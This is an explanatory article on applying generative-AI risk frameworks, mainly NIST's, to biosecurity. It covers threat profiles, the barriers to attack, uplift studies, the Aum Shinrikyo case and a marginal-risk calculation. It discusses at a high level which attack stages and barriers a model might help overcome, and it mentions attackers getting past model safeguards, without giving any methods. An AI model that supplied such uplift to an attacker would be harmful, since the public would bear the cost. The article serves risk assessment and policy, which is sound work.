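# Generative AI risk management frameworks applied to biosecurity

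## Risk management for generative AI and for dangerous biology

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of existing material to produce text, images, code or other content. Risk management frameworks give the organisations that build or use it written procedures for identifying how their systems could do harm, measuring how serious those harms are, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible for this work. Most frameworks are general, so the same procedure has to cover both a chatbot that invents legal citations and one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

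Biosecurity is protection against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents, and against misuse of the knowledge needed to make them. It relied on laws, inspectors and review committees long before generative AI existed. But a model that can explain virology to a student can also explain it to someone who intends harm, and from about 2023 governments and AI developers began to cover biological weapons in their AI risk frameworks, usually under the category CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

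Two kinds of AI are relevant to biological risk. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and code and can advise users on almost any subject. Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data to predict or design sequences, structures or functions. Either kind can be open-weight, which means that anyone can download the model's trained parameters, run the model and modify it.

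Analysts divide the route to a biological attack into stages: ideation, design, acquisition, production and release. Barriers are the technical, operational or motivational obstacles between an actor and a successful attack. One barrier is the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and find hard to pass on in writing. It gets particular attention because written advice may not remove it.

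### Hazard, threat and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. A threat is an actor with the intent and some capacity to turn a hazard into harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences.

If a hospital laboratory keeps a dangerous pathogen in a freezer, the pathogen is a hazard even when everyone in the building is trustworthy. An employee who has a key and wants to hurt people is a threat. The risk combines the chance that he takes the pathogen and uses it with the number of people who would fall ill. A second lock on the freezer would lower the risk by making theft less likely, and a stock of vaccine in the town would lower it by making an attack less severe, but the hazard would stay the same.

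A language model that can give competent advice on producing a pathogen is a hazard in the same sense. A developer that shows its model answers hard virology questions correctly has found a hazard, but it does not yet know who would use the answers, or whether that person could act on them or could have found the same information in a textbook.

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance at a task that comes from using a model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what exists without it. An experimenter can measure uplift by comparing volunteers who have a model with volunteers who have only the internet. Marginal risk is harder to measure because it also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and what other obstacles they face.

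The hospital needs the pathogen in its freezer for diagnosis or research. Most of what biosecurity deals with is likewise dual-use, with both legitimate and harmful uses, so a measure that eliminates the hazard also eliminates the benefit.

### NIST's framework and its profile for generative AI

The main general framework in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress had called for such a framework in a 2020 law. It is voluntary and meant for every sector and use. Its core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

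In NIST's framework, governing means setting up policies and a chain of responsibility. For biological misuse, that includes deciding who can stop a release and whether that person hears from anyone who understands biology. Mapping means establishing the setting in which people will use a system and what could go wrong there, including what kinds of actor might misuse the model and at which stage of an attack it could help them. Measuring means running tests and judging how far to trust them. Managing means ranking the risks, acting on them and continuing to watch them. The govern function applies to all of an organisation's risk management, while the other three apply to particular systems at particular points in their life.

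This procedure gives no figure for how much risk is too much, so each organisation sets its own tolerance. That is defensible for an ordinary product, because a company whose software fails loses customers and perhaps a lawsuit. But the harm from a biological attack would fall almost entirely on people who never dealt with the company, so the company's tolerance is a poor guide to what the public would accept.

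NIST lets users adapt the framework through "profiles", which apply the four functions to one setting or technology. It published the profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1), in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation (confident false statements), data privacy, harmful bias and environmental impacts. "CBRN Information or Capabilities" comes first, but the list is not in order of severity.

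That category was still called only "CBRN Information" when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) commented on the draft in June 2024. The final version also covers design capabilities. This substantially broadens the category, because a biological AI tool might give its user a design without explaining anything.

In its section on CBRN, which fills less than a page, NIST wrote that recent research had found language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine gave. It concluded that the models of the time did not substantially increase the operational likelihood of such an attack. The early uplift studies behind this conclusion tested models from 2023, and NIST tied the conclusion to the date of the studies, so it is not a finding about the models of late 2026.

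Other parts of the page have aged better. NIST reasoned that the effect of generative AI on biological misuse depends on what the main barriers are for malicious actors and how well a model helps overcome them. A model that can supply information matters a great deal if lack of information is the main barrier, but less if the barrier is lack of equipment or laboratory skill. NIST also said that studies of language models would miss specialised design tools, and recommended watching whether AI systems gain connections to relevant data and tools.

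NIST limited the Profile to risks with an existing base of empirical evidence and left out speculative ones. Yet the CBRN section opens with what generative AI may do "in the future", and the studies it cites found little effect. Presumably NIST included CBRN because the harm would be severe, not because there was evidence that it was likely. That is a sound reason, but it gives readers little to act on. The Profile does suggest actions for all twelve risks, over about 35 pages, but they mostly concern governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure, because those were the four topics of the working group that NIST consulted.

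### The 2025 draft on deliberate misuse

A more specific document followed from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), with the number NIST AI 800-1, deals only with people who deliberately use a model to harm public safety or national security. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many purposes. The Institute set seven objectives, addressed mainly to the company that first develops the model:

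1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, using the record of similar models already in use. It then draws up threat profiles, which are accounts of how someone might use the model to cause harm. Each one identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the bearing of the model's capabilities on each task, and the harm itself. For every profile the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
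2. Plan to manage misuse risk. The developer matches each worrying capability with safeguards, meaning measures that make misuse harder, less useful or easier to detect. It also decides in advance what to do if they prove inadequate. Several AI companies do this through capability thresholds, stated levels of model ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, where necessary. This objective concerns theft of the model's parameters by outsiders or staff. If the danger of theft rises, the Institute recommends adjusting or halting development until the developer has it in hand.
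4. Measure misuse risk. The developer starts with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a dangerous capability is absent, and moves to slower and more exact ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Separately, a "red team" plays the attacker and tries to get past the safeguards.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment. The release decision rests on evidence that the safeguards work. Whatever risk remains after them is the residual risk.
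6. Monitor and respond to misuse once people are using the model.
7. Disclose misuse risk management practices, with room to give sensitive details only to national security authorities.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed suggested practices for each objective, along with recommendations for carrying them out and examples of records that would show whether the developer had done so. The records are the most useful part for an outsider. For risk assessments, for example, the developer would keep a comparison of its past predictions with what similar models did in the world. A company that kept this record honestly for a few years would learn how accurate its forecasts were.

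The 2025 text was a second draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Institute received comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft, from July 2024. In response, it expanded its coverage of marginal risk and open models and added separate appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. The chemical and biological appendix, Appendix D, is about sixteen pages long, compared with a single page in the Profile.

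The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft leaves out many biological AI tools. It uses a 2023 executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, and many biological tools are smaller and narrower than that. The Institute acknowledged in a footnote that smaller, domain-specific models can also be misused, but left them out of scope.

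It acknowledged other limits. Harming public safety usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than anything the developer does. Imitating an attacker realistically can be dangerous or unethical. Few people have the expertise to judge a biological capability, and some of the information is closely guarded, so a software company may be unable to carry out the fourth objective by itself.

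### Where the three documents stand in late 2026

As far as NIST's own pages show, all three documents are where they were in January 2025.

The Framework is still version 1.0. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* described it in mid-2026 as under revision, and in March NIST (2026) had listed the revised version among work still to come. The White House ordered the revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and NIST reports that the task is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes concerns biological weapons. The Generative AI Profile also remains on NIST's list in its 2024 form.

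The misuse guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, appear never to have got beyond the second draft, whose comment period ended on 15 March 2025. A year later, a NIST slide on its AI evaluation guidelines listed AI 800-2 on automated evaluations, 800-3 on statistical models and 800-4 on monitoring after deployment, but not 800-1. The omission does not prove that NIST has dropped the document, but it suggests little progress. Politics is a likely explanation. On 20 January 2025, five days after the draft's release, President Trump revoked the executive order on which it was partly based.

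Later that year his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new priorities. In March 2026, NIST listed the centre's focus areas as AI adoption across the US economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. But the centre continued to test models for dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. It also chaired a task force on national security testing whose members included the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency.

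NIST's consortium of outside organisations changed in a similar way. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the consortium had dropped "safety" from its name and that one of its six new task groups would work on chemical and biological security. FedScoop also noted that the consortium had published no record of its meetings or achievements, so the existence of a task group is weak evidence of what it does.

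A second renaming came in the autumn of 2026, after an executive order to call AI "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) described how the order was changing communications at NASA, the US space agency. The change is in vocabulary. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), retitled by 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Control of the centre may be moving to the White House, however. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer there, but neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed it.

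Separate documents are now taking up parts of the old draft's subject matter. In November 2026 the centre issued a draft for comment until 22 February, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. Judging by the title, the draft concerns measurement. NIST also plans to update its incident-response guidance, and according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* it is considering a section on misuse and malfunction. For American developers, the unfinished draft of January 2025 is still the only official document that covers the full range from threat profiles to disclosure.

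### How biology manages its own risks

Biologists distinguish biosafety, which protects people and the environment from accidental exposure to or release of biological agents, from biosecurity, which deals with people who mean harm. A laboratory can be good at one and bad at the other, since sealed cabinets and filtered air do not stop a technician from walking out with a vial. The two can also conflict. For example, a safety officer wants a sign on the door that names what is inside, while a security officer would prefer that visitors not know.

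ISO 35001, a voluntary standard published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2019, covers both biosafety and biosecurity under the term "biorisk". It is meant for laboratories and other organisations that work with biological material. The organisation first assesses what it holds, what work it does, and what could happen through accident, theft or misuse. It then mitigates the risks, for example by working with a safer strain, training staff, restricting access or keeping an inventory. Finally, it uses audits, drills and incident reports to review whether the measures worked, and repeats the process. Senior management must provide the money and name the people responsible.

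This approach resembles the NIST framework. Assessment corresponds roughly to mapping and measuring, mitigation to managing, and the duties of senior management to governing. The two are similar because management standards share a general pattern, and this similarity makes them easy to combine on paper.

Oversight of dual-use research extends beyond the laboratory to what scientists may learn and publish. It addresses legitimate research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The US government adopted a policy for its funding agencies in 2012, after a dispute over whether journals should publish two influenza studies in full. It extended duties to research institutions in 2014 and introduced a separate framework for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens in 2017.

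In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy merged these into one policy, due to take effect a year later. Scientists would check each proposed project against categories of agents and foreseeable results. If the project falls within them, a committee at the institution reviews it and drafts a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency decides whether the work may go ahead. The office also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to look at computational work that could directly enable the design of dangerous agents. This is one of the few places where the biological rules touch on AI models.

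On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also paused federal funding for research that his order classed as dangerous gain-of-function work (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful). The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement. Until a successor is in force, the 2024 policy is safer to cite as an account of how such oversight works than as a settled rule. Its reach also depends on federal funding, so a company that pays for its own research can fall outside it.

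Lists of controlled agents carry more legal force. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to hold a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on a federal list, must register with the government, accept inspections, and report any loss or theft. The FBI vets the people who will have access. Export controls also use lists, many based on those of the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates such controls. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 instead prohibits biological agents by purpose and quantity, without naming any, so that a new agent would not escape the ban.

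A list of dangerous agents is easy to enforce because an inspector can compare it with what is in a laboratory's freezer. But it covers only what its compilers have thought of, which becomes a problem once software can propose biological sequences that nobody has catalogued. Synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their orders and customers, has the same problem. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes nucleic acid synthesis as fundamental to American biotechnology and open to deliberate misuse.

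### The two traditions side by side

| | AI risk management | Biological risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What a model can do or help a user to do | A pathogen, a toxin, or research that could yield a dangerous result |
| Who is responsible | Mainly the developer, largely by its own choice under the NIST documents | The institution and the scientist, with funders and government inspectors above them |
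| Usual evidence | Tests of the model, red-teaming, experience with similar models | Known properties of the agent, inventories, inspections, accident reports |
| What brings stricter control | The developer's judgement that a capability is dangerous | A name on a list, or a type of experiment |

The difference in the first row causes most of the difficulty. A laboratory knows what is in its freezer because somebody put it there, but a developer may not know what its model can do until it tests the model, and may not think to test it. For this reason, U.S. AI Safety Institute guidance lists the difficulty of predicting capabilities among its main challenges. Possession also differs, because an institution can lock up or destroy a vial, but a developer cannot retrieve the copies of an open-weight model after publishing it.

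Responsibility is clearer in biology, at least for listed agents, because an official can revoke a licence. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines spread duties beyond developers to cloud providers, hosting platforms, app makers, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. This realistically reflects how many parties handle a model, but each can assume that another has done the checking, and none faces a penalty under the guidelines for failing to check.

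Biology, though, offers AI developers only part of a solution to the problem of evidence. Laboratories have long experience of accidents, and a safety officer can learn from spills and infections at other sites, but that experience concerns biosafety. Deliberate biological attacks have been few, and the perpetrators differed so much in skill and aims that their record supports no reliable estimate of how often attacks occur. Biosecurity officers judging the likelihood of theft and AI developers judging the likelihood of misuse both depend heavily on expert opinion about people they have never met.

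## Identifying the threat: actors, scenarios and barriers

The likelihood of a biological attack depends partly on the defences against it, because a person who wants to cause harm can look for whichever weakness the defenders have left, hide his preparations, and change his plan when it fails. A biosecurity officer therefore cannot expect a ranking of threats to hold in the way a safety engineer can when fitting a valve against a boiler's most likely failure. Nor can anyone estimate the likelihood of an attack from a list of dangerous pathogens or worrying model capabilities alone.

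A capability that appears once in a list of hazards may need several threat profiles. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that finds software flaws, which needs two profiles because a criminal organisation and a state would use it differently. The same is true in biology, where the value of a model's advice depends on what its user lacks.

### The method in Appendix D

Under the Institute's method for chemical and biological threats, government agencies would supply suitable actor profiles because they know more about past incidents and about the people who might attempt another. Developers, who know what their model can do, would judge how it changes what each type of actor can do. The Institute considers detailed profiles necessary mainly when a model may advance the capabilities available to malicious actors. For other models, a comparison with an existing model is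 usually enough.

Key evidence about malicious actors is confidential, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so a company without a government partner has to work from broad categories and public history.

The developer begins by choosing an actor. States often have several expert scientists, large resources and specialised facilities, and may be pursuing national objectives. For non-state actors, the Institute gives three illustrative profiles: an organised violent group with some funding and possible access to suitable facilities, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience in a relevant field, and a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but little expertise or money. It has no separate profile for someone who already works in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the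 field, treats insiders as a distinct type because they can bypass identity and authorisation checks, making a model's safeguards less effective.

The developer then rates the actor on four dimensions:

- scientific expertise and laboratory experience, including tacit knowledge and colleagues who can help;
- time, including any deadline the actor has set or faces;
- ability to obtain materials, which covers money, suppliers and access to facilities;
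- ability to get at AI models and use them well, which ranges from writing good prompts to retraining a model, getting past its safeguards or stealing it.

The first three would be familiar to anyone who assessed terrorist groups before AI. The fourth matters because two people may get very different help from the same model.

The Institute describes three broad scenarios: the release of a known agent that spreads from person to person and could start an epidemic, the release of a known chemical or non-transmissible agent where many people gather, and the design or release of an enhanced or new agent. The scenarios differ in the skill they require and the harm they could do, so an actor who is a plausible threat in one may not be in another.

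The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts its scenarios by what the model contributes: threshold reduction, capability enhancement or novel agent development. Threshold reduction presumably concerns newcomers, while capability enhancement concerns people who are already capable. The report links its test of hazardous biological knowledge to all three categories, so readers cannot tell from a high score which one applies.

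Finally, the developer considers the barriers the actor faces. Technical barriers are scientific, such as a lack of tacit knowledge, gaps between disciplines and the difficulty of working out why an experiment failed. Operational barriers are logistical, and include premises, equipment, money, staff and suppliers who check their customers. Motivational barriers include never having thought of a biological attack, believing it to be too difficult, moral inhibition and fear of being identified. The Institute thinks a model could lower all three kinds. It can explain the science and troubleshoot failed experiments, and it can help with logistics even though it cannot supply a building. It can also make a complicated project look manageable and reduce the need for accomplices, any of whom might talk to the police.

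### One model, two actors

Suppose a developer finds that its new model answers advanced biology questions correctly, drafts plans for laboratory work, suggests why an experiment failed, and helps users run design software. The developer considers two people who want to cause mass harm, and assumes for the moment that the safeguards stop neither. One is a novice with modest savings and no laboratory training. The other is a scientist with a doctorate in a relevant field and laboratory access through work.

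| Barrier | Novice | Trained scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: knowledge | Falls a long way | Already low in the scientist's own field, and falls in neighbouring fields |
| Technical: tacit knowledge | Mostly stays | Low before the model arrived, at least for familiar work |
| Operational | Mostly stays, though planning becomes easier | Lower from the start because of the job, and changes little |
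| Motivational | May fall, because the project looks easier and needs fewer people | Mostly stays, because the scientist already knew roughly how hard it would be |

Good evidence supports the first row for the novice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. They also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available and would rate low on the fourth dimension.

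The second row has weaker support. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on parts of a longer virology procedure. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, though they made modest gains in intermediate steps. Those models are now more than a year old. The review also mentions a later analysis, which argues that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier and that current models can guide a user accurately through demanding work. A novice needs accurate guidance to succeed, but only a trial with people at the bench can show whether it is enough. "Mostly stays" is the best reading of the results so far, and new results could overturn it.

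Evidence is thinnest for the third row. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that evaluates biological risk, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood. Most tests cover design and production in a laboratory, so a developer that assumes its model does not help with logistics has little test evidence for that assumption.

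Scientists stand to gain mainly at the edges of their existing expertise. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and expect experts in adjacent fields to use a model to work in the field they don't know. An attack draws on several disciplines and few people are good at all of them, so a model might allow a scientist who once needed two colleagues to work alone.

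An actor has to overcome every barrier, so the number overcome is not a measure of risk. The Institute notes that overcoming technical barriers but not operational ones may limit the harm. In this case, the novice is likely to fail at the laboratory work or earlier, while the scientist may face few barriers other than motive.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented test of these categories, the Japanese apocalyptic cult Aum Shinrikyo, predates generative AI. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive known programme by a non-state group. Most of the detail comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2011) reported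 that the team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Bleek worked on the early stages of that research, so the two accounts are not independent.

Under the Institute's scheme, Aum was an organised violent group that rated high on most dimensions. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The cult owned property, built production facilities and worked intermittently on the programme for several years. It attempted several releases between 1990 and 1993, none of which is known to have harmed anyone.

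Aum also behaved like the adversary a threat profile describes. It avoided traceable sources of material. Its leaders dismantled their facilities in 1990 when they expected a police raid, then started again two years later. The group pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones, then turned to them as a substitute, and in 1995 it carried out the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. A defender who had assessed only the biological hazard would have correctly predicted that the programme would fail but underestimated the danger from the group.

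Motivational barriers had largely gone by then. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally took part in crimes that escalated from concealing a death to attempted mass murder, and Bleek found little sign that moral inhibition held them back. Money had removed many of the operational barriers. The technical ones remained, and Bleek concludes that the case particularly shows the importance of tacit knowledge in working with living organisms. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, made the same point when he presented the study. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that biological work needs a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. The head of the programme had trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one he needed, so an assessor who recorded only "doctoral-level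 biologist" would have rated him too highly.

This supports the view that money and general scientific education are not enough for practical competence, but it does not establish how much of the failure came from missing tacit knowledge. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined because the programme went wrong at several stages, and success at any one of them would probably have led to failure at the next. He attributes Aum's problems as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task. For instance, the cult moved to large-scale production without evidence that what it had was dangerous. A competent adviser might have corrected that bad judgement without doing any laboratory work. To the extent that Aum failed for such reasons, its failure is less reassuring about a similar group with a good AI model.

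There are other reasons to be cautious about generalising from Aum. It was a very strange organisation, whose leaders were also interested in earthquake machines. Its members gave their accounts many years later, some of them from death row. Investigators learned of its biological weapons programme because the cult succeeded with a different weapon, and a programme that failed quietly and never led to an arrest would not appear in any study. The case is evidence of how high a barrier was in the early 1990s, but it cannot show how far a model would lower that barrier now. Danzig's team was not very reassured by the case and compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which many chambers prove harmless but some are loaded.

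### Novices or skilled actors first

Developers have limited time for testing, so they have to decide whose misuse to study first. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that experts disagree considerably about how seriously to take the threat, especially from lone attackers.

The best argument for starting with novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would commit mass murder with a biological weapon if it were easy, regardless of training in biology. A country of 100 million people would contain 100 such people. If 100,000 of its inhabitants had advanced training in biology, the expected number of would-be attackers among them would be 0.1. A model that enabled even a few of the untrained would-be attackers would then add more attackers than one that helped every trained scientist. Dario Amodei, chief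 executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has made a version of this argument, quoted in Transformer. He fears that many malicious but otherwise average people exist, and that one of them would eventually kill millions if doing so became easy.

History gives the argument some support. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain its deadliest biological attack in modern times. Skill has become more common, but attacks have not. One explanation is that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill, and a model that supplied the skill would remove that protection.

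Advocates of putting skilled actors first reply that the novice in the calculation cannot yet do the work. Experts know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and already have laboratory experience, so any improvement in a model should become useful to them earlier than to novices. A developer that tests only novices could find no effect and release a model that already makes competent people more dangerous. Skilled actors could also do greater damage, particularly with enhanced or new agents. Chan and colleagues observe that states and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms, because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more when backed by specialists and advanced facilities. Amodei also raises this possibility, so his position is not simply that novices should come first.

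The disagreement depends on two open questions. The first is how much the difficulty of practical laboratory work holds novices back. The 100 people in the illustration matter little if that barrier is solid, but their number becomes decisive if models erode it. The second is whether people trained in biology are less willing to do harm. The record since 2001 suggests that they are, but there have been too few attacks to prove it.

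Which group deserves priority depends on the scenario. For known agents, the number of possible attackers matters a great deal, so novices deserve close attention. For new or enhanced agents, skilled actors should come first, since a novice is unlikely to be able to develop one. Focusing on these two groups also leaves out a large group in the middle. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. They also far outnumber scientists with doctorates. The Institute's illustrative profiles go from "limited expertise" straight to advanced expertise, so a developer following them could easily forget to test anyone in between.

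### An assessment that starts from the laboratory

*Biosecurity Risk Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Synthetic Biology* (De Haro, 2024) is written for the people who manage risk at laboratories and universities. De Haro works in the environmental health and safety office of the California Institute of Technology, and the method resembles an ordinary laboratory assessment of a proposed new piece of equipment.

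The assessment has seven steps. The assessor identifies how the scientists want to use the AI system, looks up a starting risk level for that application, considers the system's weaknesses, such as poor data or opaque reasoning, and rates how mature and how automated it is. The assessor then plots the possible consequences by likelihood and severity, chooses measures to reduce the risk, and reviews the result as circumstances change. Starting risk levels range from low for vaccine development to very high for designing genes from scratch.

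None of these steps requires the assessor to describe an adversary. De Haro defines a threat as any potential danger, with or without intent, and the method suits a laboratory that knows its staff and wants to check whether a tool might cause them problems. It is much less suited to assessing deliberate misuse. The maturity scale gives the most advanced systems a low risk rating because they tend to be reliable and well governed, and gives early and obsolete systems a high one. This is sensible when users are honest, but greater capability and reliability would also make a system more useful to an attacker, so the scale can give a lower rating to a system that poses a greater risk of misuse.

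De Haro's worked example has the same difficulty. It rates "ChatGPT 4.0" as a low risk overall, partly because the model refused direct requests for help with weapons and could not do laboratory work or operate design tools. But a determined adversary would not stop at a direct request, and the assessment did not cover three of the five weaknesses on De Haro's list, including reliability. The point about tools is also out of date, since Chan and colleagues describe systems that plan work, call on specialist software and direct laboratory robots. The rating was reasonable for a particular model in a well-run laboratory, but it should not be used to judge the risk of misuse of language models more broadly.

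### Accidents by legitimate users

Unintended consequences appear throughout the list of vulnerabilities in De Haro's method, whereas a footnote in the Institute's guidelines excludes accidental harm. One sentence on threat profiles in the guidelines' biology appendix does say, though, that organisations may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre in Baltimore, objected twice to the guidelines' restriction to deliberate misuse. In its comments on the first draft, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it asked the Institute either to include accidents or to state the restriction in the title, and to write a second document. The Center argued that a biosecurity assessment should establish whether a model makes severe harm to the public more likely,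 "regardless of human intent".

*NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's response to the second draft of the NIST guidance, asked for accidents to have a more prominent place in the threat profiles. The Center reasoned that because almost everyone who uses a model for biology means well, these users will probably cause a significant share of the harm. For example, a model might give instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

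The Center also worried that the guidelines could lead to dangerous experiments that nobody would otherwise have done. A developer whose testers got alarming answers from a model might feel pressure to check in a laboratory whether the answers were right. The Center wanted the Institute to advise developers explicitly against testing models by synthesizing dangerous transmissible agents, and to recommend harmless substitutes.

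The argument from numbers is persuasive about how often accidents will happen, though the Center offered no data and said the exact routes to harm were still unclear. It is less persuasive about how severe they will be. Many laboratory accidents injure one or two people, and a framework concerned with mass casualties can reasonably give those less weight. But the Institute's exclusion is hard to defend for accidents involving agents that spread.

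Including legitimate users would take more than adding a line to a threat profile, because they have no hostile aim and the motivational barriers do not apply to them. Refusals designed to frustrate an attacker do not help a student who has received a plausible but dangerous instruction. The student needs accurate answers and warnings. Greater accuracy would also help the attacker, so a developer can reduce one risk while raising the other. A separate profile for legitimate users, recording their training, supervision and the work they are likely to attempt, would at least let the developer see that trade-off before release.

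## Estimating added risk when attacks are rare

Threat profiles describe who might misuse a model. A developer deciding whether to release it also needs to estimate its marginal risk, the only kind of risk that the U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guidelines cover. The estimate starts from expected harm.

Expected harm is the average that would emerge if the same year could happen many times over. For one type of actor, it is the number of attempts per year (A), multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds (S) and by the average consequence of a success (C), measured for example in deaths. Adding up the types of actor gives the total:

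H = Σ (Aᵢ × Sᵢ × Cᵢ)

Marginal risk = H with the model − H without the model

A model may affect every term. It may lead people to think an attack is feasible, and some of them may then attempt one, which raises A. Good advice from the model raises S, and helping a skilled actor with a more dangerous agent raises C. Health agencies might also use the same model to spot an outbreak sooner or develop a treatment, which would lower C. An uplift study mainly helps estimate the change in S.

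### The three factors in Appendix D

The Institute does not state this formula, but its appendix on chemical and biological misuse asks for much of the same information. The developer picks scenarios that span different scales of harm, then assesses each one by three factors:

- Severity of potential harm is the size and scope of the damage if the actor succeeds. It includes illness and death, damage to animals, plants and the environment, economic and security losses, and wider disruption. The Institute considers it especially important for agents that spread and for those without a reliable treatment.
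- Counterfactual effect is the increase in risk beyond what the actor could already do. It is small for someone who already has a good chance of success by another route, such as a professional in a well-equipped laboratory.
- Likelihood that the model overcomes a barrier is a forecast of whether models will gain the necessary ability within the period under assessment. The Institute thinks models may help more readily with technical barriers than with operational ones.

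Severity corresponds to C, and the other two factors mostly concern the change in S. None of them directly covers how many people will try. Under the main text of the guidelines, developers should consider the number of malicious actors and their motives, but the appendix relies on government agencies to judge how likely attempts are. A company without a government partner could therefore assess all three factors and still have no estimate of A.

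The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the Institute to recommend that developers consult social scientists, who are better placed than software engineers or virologists to gather information about how malicious actors behave. It also wanted some of the experts to be independent of the developer, because employees have an interest in the result.

### A worked example

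The numbers in this example are invented, and the stages have no names because the arithmetic is the same whatever they are.

| Stage | Chance of success without the model | Most that any model could multiply it by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 |

An attempt succeeds only if every stage does, so the probability of success is S = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one attempt in a thousand. A model that doubles the chance of success at stage 3 raises S to 0.002.

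Suppose attempts occur once every ten years without the model, and the model also triples their rate because more people think they can succeed. Expected successes rise sixfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0006 a year. If the average success kills 10,000 people, expected deaths rise from one to six a year, so the marginal risk is five expected deaths a year. A test of the model at stage 3 would detect only the doubling.

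The last column of the table follows from the limit that a probability cannot exceed 1. A stage that already succeeds half the time can at most double its chance of success. A model that made both stage 1 and stage 4 certain would raise S only to 0.004, while one that made stage 3 certain would raise it to 0.01. Developers therefore have most to learn from testing the stages where people usually fail. But modest help at every stage also multiplies. Doubling all five chances would raise S to 0.032, more than making the hardest stage certain would.

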